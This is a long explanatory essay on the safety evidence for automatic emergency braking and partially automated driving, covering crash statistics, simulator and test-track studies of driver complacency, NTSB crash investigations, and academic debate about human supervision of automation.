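These systems have now been in use long enough that the pessimism about them can be checked against crash data. The best American data come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pool their records. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police crash reports from 13 states. Forward collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by an estimated 16% (95% confidence interval 13% to 20%). Warning combined with automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car if a collision is imminent, reduced them by an estimated 49% (48% to 50%).

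Of every 100 such crashes among cars with neither system, about 84 would remain with a warning alone and 51 with both. The warning evidently prevents some crashes, so the calculations don't show that drivers ignore all of these alarms. Professional drivers seem to benefit too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarised an analysis of video from commercial fleets, in which trucks with collision warning had 22% fewer crashes. But most of the crashes that a car warning is supposed to prevent still happened. Possible reasons are disuse, a warning that came too late, a sensor that missed the hazard, or a driver who heard the alarm and still couldn't stop. Police reports don't record false alarms, so the crash data can't separate these explanations.

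Newer data cover more vehicles but no longer isolate the warning's effect, because few recent models have a warning without automatic braking. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) extended the analysis to 98 million vehicles and 16 states. Automatic braking, always accompanied by a warning, reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 41.8%. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models.

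These estimates compare how often cars run into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hits them from behind. The second number stands in for how much the cars are driven, since a forward-facing system shouldn't affect it. If cars that brake suddenly are hit from behind more often, this method would make the system look better than it is. Any such bias appears to be small, because an analysis using actual mileage estimated a 50% reduction, against 48% from the usual method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

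The researchers knew which systems each car had, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. A car whose driver had switched off automatic braking still counts as having it, so the estimates include the effects of disuse but don't show how common it is. The same limitation applies to PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which found that cars with automatic braking were overrepresented in front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. The technology may work less well in those conditions, but the analysis did not measure its effectiveness directly.

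### What automatic braking escapes

Bayes' theorem applies to a decision to brake just as it does to a decision to sound an alarm. But automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver believing the alarm and responding. If a driver has learned from 49 false alarms to ignore the fiftieth, the car can still brake. Some systems brake without warning the driver first. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, evaluated one that did so at speeds up to 19 miles per hour.

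The low base rate may also affect automatic braking less than it affects warnings. A warning has to come early enough for a person to look up, understand the situation and brake, whereas an automatic system can wait. By the time it has to act, attentive drivers have usually braked already and many harmless situations have passed. A larger share of the remaining situations are real emergencies, and the sensors can more easily distinguish these from harmless ones.

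False braking matters more than false warnings, however, because drivers can ignore a needless sound, but a needless stop affects both the driver and anyone following. Almost all new American vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have automatic braking, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A stricter federal standard would require the systems to activate at speeds up to 90 miles per hour. In November 2026, the government proposed delaying that standard from 2029 to 2031 for major carmakers, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. Engineers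 could catch more of the difficult cases by lowering the threshold for braking, but unless the sensors also improve, cars would brake unnecessarily more often.

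## How the warnings compare with evidence from partially automated cars

Automatic braking acts for a second or two and then leaves the driver in charge, whereas partial automation steers and controls speed for as long as the driver keeps it on. Few people in 1992 expected partial automation to develop as it did. Engineers demonstrated automated lane changes and close-formation driving on a San Diego highway in 1997, but the project's backers soon agreed that a fully automated highway was "too much of a 'conceptual leap'", as de Winter, Happee and colleagues recount in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014). Carmakers instead added functions to cars on ordinary roads. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had been on sale since 1995. Combining it with automatic steering produced partial automation, which engineers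 now call Level 2.

A dedicated lane would have kept out most of the things that automated cars handle poorly. On ordinary roads, a Level 2 car meets stopped vehicles, roadworks and bad human drivers, and its sensors miss some of them, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Alexandra Mueller, who studies these systems at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), stresses in *Advanced driver assistance* that a Level 2 system can never replace the driver.

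In one respect, the 1990s warnings fit partially automated cars better than they fit the automated highway. Gaps on the automated highway would have been a quarter of a second, so even an attentive driver could have done little about a failure. A driver two seconds behind the next car can often respond if they are looking ahead, so their attention matters much more.

At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives without supervision in set conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell it in the United States, in the 2024 model year. Because drivers aren't expected to monitor the car, complacent monitoring is no longer a concern, but poor recovery of control still is. In the Federal Highway Administration's simulator, some drivers handled the exit from the automated lane poorly even with 60 seconds' notice.

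### Drivers with less to do

A person who steers has to look at the road at least every three seconds or so to stay in lane. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to do this, but automatic steering removes the need. De Winter and colleagues expected this to make a large difference to drivers, and reviewed the available experiments to check.

Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum when driving manually, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car also steered. In 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on a dashboard display, they completed 112% as many with adaptive cruise control as in manual driving, and 261% as many when the car also steered. Experimenters had set those tasks, so the figures show how much attention drivers could spare and not what they would choose to do with it. (The reviewers left out the Minnesota experiments by Desmond,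 Hancock and Monette, among others, because of how those papers reported their data.)

Drivers can also use their spare attention to watch the road. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if experimenters instructed or motivated them to look for objects, but were less aware if they turned to another task. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which complacency arises when tasks compete for attention, and it means that a low workload isn't harmful in itself.

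Even drivers with nothing else to do can get worse at watching. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked 60 licensed drivers to sit in a simulated automated car and look out for vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, a hazard the car could not detect. According to Rice University's *Warning* (2019), accuracy was at best close to 88% in the first ten minutes and fell by 7% to 21% over the 40-minute drive. Those figures compare drivers with themselves earlier in the same trip, and people driving by hand for 40 minutes may get worse too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervising a car is a vigilance task than that automation makes drivers less vigilant.

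George Nasser and colleagues at Macquarie University had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation, as Downes reported in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (2025). With automation, people rated their own awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. If drivers can't tell that they have lost track of the road, telling them to take over when they feel unsure won't help much.

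### Looking at the hazard and still hitting it

Researchers tested the obvious remedy, making drivers look at the road, with 106 Volvo employees on the AstaZero test track in Sweden. Each participant supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly, following another car at 70 kilometres per hour. After half an hour the lead car swerved, revealing a stationary dummy car or a bag of garbage about three seconds ahead.

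The car then braked by itself in the first experiment but not in the other two, where the researchers tried several ways of preparing the drivers. Some received warnings when they looked away too much, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. About a week beforehand, one group had classroom training on what the car could not handle, with videos of how a driver should behave.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw it but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

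De Waard and colleagues had suspected the same of the drivers in their simulated highway emergency in the 1990s. One objection then was that people would react faster in a real car, but this study used real cars. It was still an experiment, with a safety driver on board, and participants had heard that it was about their experience of autonomous driving, so some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. Drivers might also reasonably decide to run over a bag of garbage, so the crashes into the dummy car are more worrying.

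### A crash in San Antonio

The best evidence about drivers on public roads comes from crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed two crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was steering and holding the speed at nearly 75 miles per hour in a 70 zone. A Honda, whose driver was impaired by alcohol, had stopped ahead in the same lane. The driver of a Chevrolet travelling between the two cars saw the Honda and moved quickly to the right, which left the Ford heading straight for the Honda.

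The Ford's driver kept looking at the infotainment screen, probably at the navigation, and only briefly at the road. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, but each short glance ahead restarted the timer for the distraction alert. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The Ford was covering about 110 feet every second, and the impact killed the Honda's driver.

If the timer counts only continuous time looking away, a driver can satisfy a monitoring system without supervising the car. Suppose an alert sounds after five continuous seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks down at a screen for four seconds and up for half a second will never hear it, despite spending almost 90% of the time looking at the screen. A better system would add up the time spent looking away across glances.

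Automatic braking didn't prevent the crash either. The Ford was traveling at highway speed in the dark, and a stationary car was likely more than its collision-avoidance systems could handle. Those conditions also make a hazard harder for a person to see, so the driver most needed automatic braking when it was least likely to work.

The NTSB attributed the distraction to over-reliance on the automation. It inferred this from the driver's behaviour, much as aviation investigators used to infer complacency, though people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. But a manual driver who looked at the road so little would probably have drifted out of the lane and had to look up, which supports the NTSB's inference.

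The second crash, eight days later, is harder to interpret. Another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in a Philadelphia work zone and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking, had probably been using a phone, and was driving at 72 miles per hour where the limit was 45. Investigators again found that the driver had relied too much on the system, but any of the other factors alone might have caused the crash. The crash exposed two more design faults. The camera could not distinguish drivers watching the road from drivers looking at a phone held up in their line of sight to the road, and NTSB (2026) noted that drivers could set the car's speed control to as much as 20 miles per hour above the limit.

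In its first ratings of the safeguards on partial automation, IIHS gave an overall rating of "poor" to systems from eight brands, including Tesla, BMW, Ford and Volvo, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). The United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB finished its investigation in March 2026, although IIHS and Europe's car-assessment programme test for it.

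Some carmakers try to keep drivers involved instead of detecting when their attention drifts. Mueller describes "cooperative steering", which lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching off the automation. This gives the driver a reason to keep watching the road, and is close to the co-operative automation that Stanton and Marsden preferred in the 1990s.

### What crash rates can and can't show

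American regulators have opened several investigations into these systems. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) describes one into driver-assistance software whose users had hit stopped vehicles, as in San Antonio. A larger one, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million Teslas with the Full Self-Driving system. The agency was examining 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted Xinhua story. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked down for a dropped phone.

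Counts of such crashes are weak evidence of how dangerous the systems are, because nobody outside the companies knows how many miles drivers cover with the automation on, and the crash records are incomplete. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, noted that the federal files on the crashes they covered were redacted. Also, not every crash with the automation on is a failure of monitoring. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

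In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared crashes per mile among similar cars with different equipment, using police reports from 17 states and mileage from odometer readings. Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those that had automatic steering as well.

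The difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so something other than partial automation, about the cars or their owners, was probably responsible. Headlights may be part of the explanation. IIHS (2024) explained that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights and that the differences were greatest after dark. Among BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on crashes in which a car left its lane, the only crashes she could examine.

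She concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. She also didn't find the increase in crashes that one might have expected from the experiments on monitoring. Neither result is strong, because she knew which cars had the system but not when drivers were using it. If a system doubled the risk of a crash while it was on, but drivers used it for only 5% of their miles, total crashes would rise by 5%, which a study like this could easily miss. The cars also dated from 2013 to 2019 and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

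Some field evidence is more favourable. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac owners by LeBlanc and colleagues, who found that hard braking was less common when GM's partial automation was on than when drivers were in control or using adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. Hard braking often means that someone noticed a problem late, so this suggests the system keeps cars out of some difficult situations, although hard braking would also be less common if drivers missed some problems entirely.

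The warning about disuse holds for some systems more than others. Mueller reports that researchers who inspected more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships in 2023 found automatic braking switched on in 93% of them. Among cars that had only a warning for drifting out of lane, 57% had it on. Drivers evidently tolerate a system that stays quiet until an emergency, but many switch off one that sounds often. In an earlier survey, lane systems that vibrated were more likely to be switched on than those that beeped, so annoyance probably matters as well as accuracy.

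### Hancock's later view and his critics

Parasuraman died in 2015, so the later arguments are Hancock's. In *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles* (2019), Hancock moved from the individual driver to wider social questions, particularly who is responsible when a self-driving system fails and how such vehicles would change the societies that adopted them. He also repeated the older warning that people are poorly suited to monitoring, calling them "magnificently disqualified" for it.

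The journal *Ergonomics* published several replies. In *The horse has bolted!*, Salmon (2019) urged the discipline to catch up with vehicles that were already arriving. The most critical reply was *Pitfalls of automation* by Joost de Winter, lead author of the 2014 review. He asked whether the usual story about automation was faulty, and admitted to having told it himself. About 1.2 million people die on the roads every year, mostly through human error, and he thought researchers who dwelt on the pitfalls might delay a technology that could prevent many of these deaths.

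De Winter questioned the claim that people are poor monitors, because laboratory tests of vigilance use signals that are deliberately hard to detect. In a 1963 experiment, listeners missed about 70% of sounds that were 0.6 decibels louder than the background, but only about 1% when the difference was 2.1 decibels. A stopped car in the road is more like the louder sound. This is a fair criticism of the laboratory work, but it doesn't explain the behavior of the Volvo employees, who saw the obstacle clearly.

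He also pointed out that inattention in an ordinary car causes a crash if something is in the way, while in an automated car it does so only if the automation fails at the same moment. As an invented example, suppose a person driving by hand misses one hazard in 1,000, and the automation misses one in 100. If a person supervising the automation overlooks one in 20 of the hazards it misses, there is a crash every 2,000 hazards, half as often as when driving by hand, even though the supervisor is far less attentive. If the supervisor overlooks one in five, there is a crash every 500 hazards, twice as often as when driving by hand.

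The disagreement is largely about quantities that nobody has measured well. The calculation also assumes that the car's failures and the driver's are unrelated, but what happened in San Antonio suggests otherwise. People also tend to watch automation less closely as it gets better.

Hancock answered the replies in an article called "Some promises in the pitfalls", a reversal of his original title. De Winter still considered the pitfalls in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), which begins with a survey of six of them and then debates whether driver and car should share the driving or take turns.

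In *Driving Into the Future* (2020), Hancock argued that human drivers are much better than their reputation. The US had 1.13 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2018. Counting all the moments when two vehicles could have collided and didn't, he put human reliability well above 99.9999%, and thought this would make the grand claims for automated safety hard to fulfil. Owens and colleagues had made a similar point in 1992. The argument is a good reason not to underrate drivers, but it doesn't show whether people or machines are safer. A person and a machine driving the same mile have about the same number of opportunities to collide, so the comparison depends only on their crashes per mile.

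Hancock nevertheless expected that eventually only enthusiasts would drive, much as hobbyists now run steam trains. He thought the change would come in jumps, starting with commercial transport.

### Cars without a supervising driver

Commercial services have indeed gone first. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. According to Mueller, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS compared them with human drivers in the same cities and years, and found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people report to police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. These results count against Hancock's doubts about safety. But they come from one company, which chose where to operate and volunteered its mileage, so they don't show that every driverless car will do as well.

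Results from robotaxis are also no evidence for partial automation, because a robotaxi has no supervisor to become complacent and its developer can't count on a passenger to catch its mistakes. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. Regulators opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

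Some of the 1990s ideas about roads now get little attention. In 2020, Hancock and several colleagues named mobility, trust, managing failures, independent testing and political support as challenges facing drivers of automated vehicles. In *Human-centred design of next generation transportation infrastructure with connected and automated vehicles*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed that roads were missing from this list, even though the 2020 paper mentioned a need to improve them. They argued that adapting the road matters at least as much as improving the car.

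### What the 1992 list left out

Hancock and Parasuraman's five issues included training and licensing, and drivers still largely have to teach themselves to use automated features. In *The psychology of self-driving cars*, the engineering psychologist Ronald McLeod recalls collecting a new car with such features, receiving "no training whatsoever", and driving it into Glasgow's rush-hour traffic.

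Their list did not include the names carmakers give their products. Tesla named its systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, though both need constant supervision. A name can give drivers a false idea of what a car can do before they have driven it, and experience may not correct that idea if the car performs well for months. The operator of an automated highway would have set and explained the rules, and would have had far less need than a carmaker to advertise.

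The list also did not cover cars that change after their owners have learned to use them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it fixed them with a software update. Such updates let a company correct a fault across its whole fleet within weeks, which aircraft makers of the 1970s could not have done. But an update can also change how the car handles a situation its driver thought they understood. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people watched automation more closely when its reliability changed every ten minutes. Software updates might in principle keep drivers alert in the same way, but they are much less frequent, and a driver whose car updates overnight may not find out what changed until the car does something unexpected.
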